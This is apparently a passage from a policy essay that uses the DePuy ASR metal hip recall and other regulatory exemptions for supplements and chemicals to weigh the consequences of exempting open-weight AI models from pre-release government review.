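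The best-known failure is the ASR, a hip implant from Johnson & Johnson's DePuy in which both joint surfaces were metal. Such joints wear more slowly than metal against plastic, which made them attractive for younger patients. But the ASR shed tiny metal particles that could damage the surrounding tissue and enter the blood.

DePuy introduced the ASR outside the United States in 2003. The FDA cleared a version in August 2005 without clinical data because it resembled earlier implants, according to a copy of the record published by Innolitics. In 2007 Australia's joint registry, which tracks how long implants last, reported that unusually many ASR patients needed repeat surgery (*Framing the failure of medical implants*). The FDA still cleared another version in July 2008, again without a clinical study.

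DePuy recalled the ASR in August 2010, after about 93,000 patients around the world had received one, according to *Living with a recalled implant*. British registry data showed that about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years. Unlike the deaths from ephedra, failures this common would have been easy to detect. In a trial of 200 patients, about 25 would have needed another operation in that time. But patients would have had to wait five years for an implant that many surgeons expected to be an improvement.

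That delay is the main argument for quick clearance. *An Overview of Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Legislation* credits American device law with a large expansion in technology and treatments, including in heart and brain surgery. But it covers device law as a whole, so it doesn't show how many of the new devices would have arrived later, or cost more, without the 510(k) route.

In 2016 the FDA began to require full approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements. The quicker route remains open to most other devices.

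### Why the hip came off the market sooner

| | Supplements | Existing chemicals, 1976–2016 | 510(k) devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company had to show before sale | Nothing, or evidence of safety for a new ingredient | Nothing | Similarity to an earlier device |
| The best-known failure | Ephedra | Asbestos | The ASR hip |
| Time from early warning or first official action to removal | 11 years (1993–2004) | 45 years (1979–2024) | Three years (2007–2010) |
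| Did the exemption end? | No | Mostly, in 2016 | Only for some products |

The burden of proof explains much of the delay with ephedra and asbestos, because regulators had strong reasons for concern long before they could win in court. The ASR's maker withdrew the implant without a court order after Australian and British registries showed that it failed unusually often. The registries recorded how many patients had received each implant and how many had needed another operation, which made it possible to calculate a failure rate. The FDA had only scattered complaints about ephedra and no reliable count of users.

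An exemption therefore does less damage when someone independent collects good data after the product is sold. It does the most damage when the regulator has to prove harm and companies don't have to produce the evidence, as was the case with chemicals before 2016.

The supplement market was the clearest example of companies moving products into an exempt class, since a false label could save them years of drug trials. Device makers had a subtler incentive to describe a new design as a small change, as Boeing did with MCAS. The chemicals law gave companies less opportunity to pass off new products as exempt, because they couldn't add a new substance to the 1970s list.

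### Which of these effects could reach open-weight AI

Exempting open-weight models shifts the burden of proof less than the 1994 Act did for supplements. American developers don't have to prove that a closed model is safe either, so the government mainly loses an early look. The larger problem would come after release, when the framework reportedly doesn't restrict open models either. An official who wanted to act against one would need another legal power and enough evidence to use it. The FDA took nearly seven years to go from its first proposal on ephedra to a ban, while the best models' time horizons grow tenfold in one year at the pace METR measured in November.

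The 2005 ephedra ruling would be an especially bad precedent for AI. If officials had to prove that a model was dangerous, and could not act merely because nobody had shown it to be safe, a saturated or unfinished test would count in the developer's favour. Congress could avoid this by letting a regulator act when a competent evaluator cannot rule out a specified danger. OpenAI took roughly this approach to Astra's cyber rating.

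Test data is much less scarce for open-weight models than it was for chemicals. The EPA had to write a rule to get a chemical tested, whereas CAISI could download GLM-5.2. Universities and companies can do the same, so outsiders may learn more about what an open model can do than about a closed rival. But they lack information about how people use it. Metabolife had a telephone line, but an open-weight developer has no comparable record of what people do with its model on their own computers. A review before release would not provide that information, which would have to come from hosting companies, victims and investigators. AI has no equivalent of Australia's joint replacement registry.

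Developers now have little reason to publish weights just to escape review. A drug maker that passes off its product as a supplement avoids years of trials, while an AI developer would avoid at most 30 days of voluntary review and give away a model it could have sold. Customers may even prefer models the government has tested, as White House officials feared. The incentive would be much stronger if Congress made testing compulsory only for closed models, particularly if the tester could block a release. Developers might then look for an easy way to qualify as open, such as publishing the weights under a licence that few customers could use. The law would need a precise definition of "open-weight", and the administration has not published any definition its framework may contain.

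Defenders of supplements argue that harm is rare relative to use. That argument applies to everyday mistakes by AI models, but not to a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because one user in a million could injure thousands of people who never chose to use the model.

The biggest difference is that nobody can recall an AI model's weights after release, even if a regulator proves the model unsafe and the government stops American companies from hosting it. Shops could take ephedra off their shelves, and poisonings fell by 98 per cent. Recalling the ASR hip achieved less, because surgeons could stop implanting it but patients who already had one needed an operation to remove it. Congress could end the exemption for AI, as it did for chemicals, but a review before release would then protect people only from models whose weights were still unpublished.
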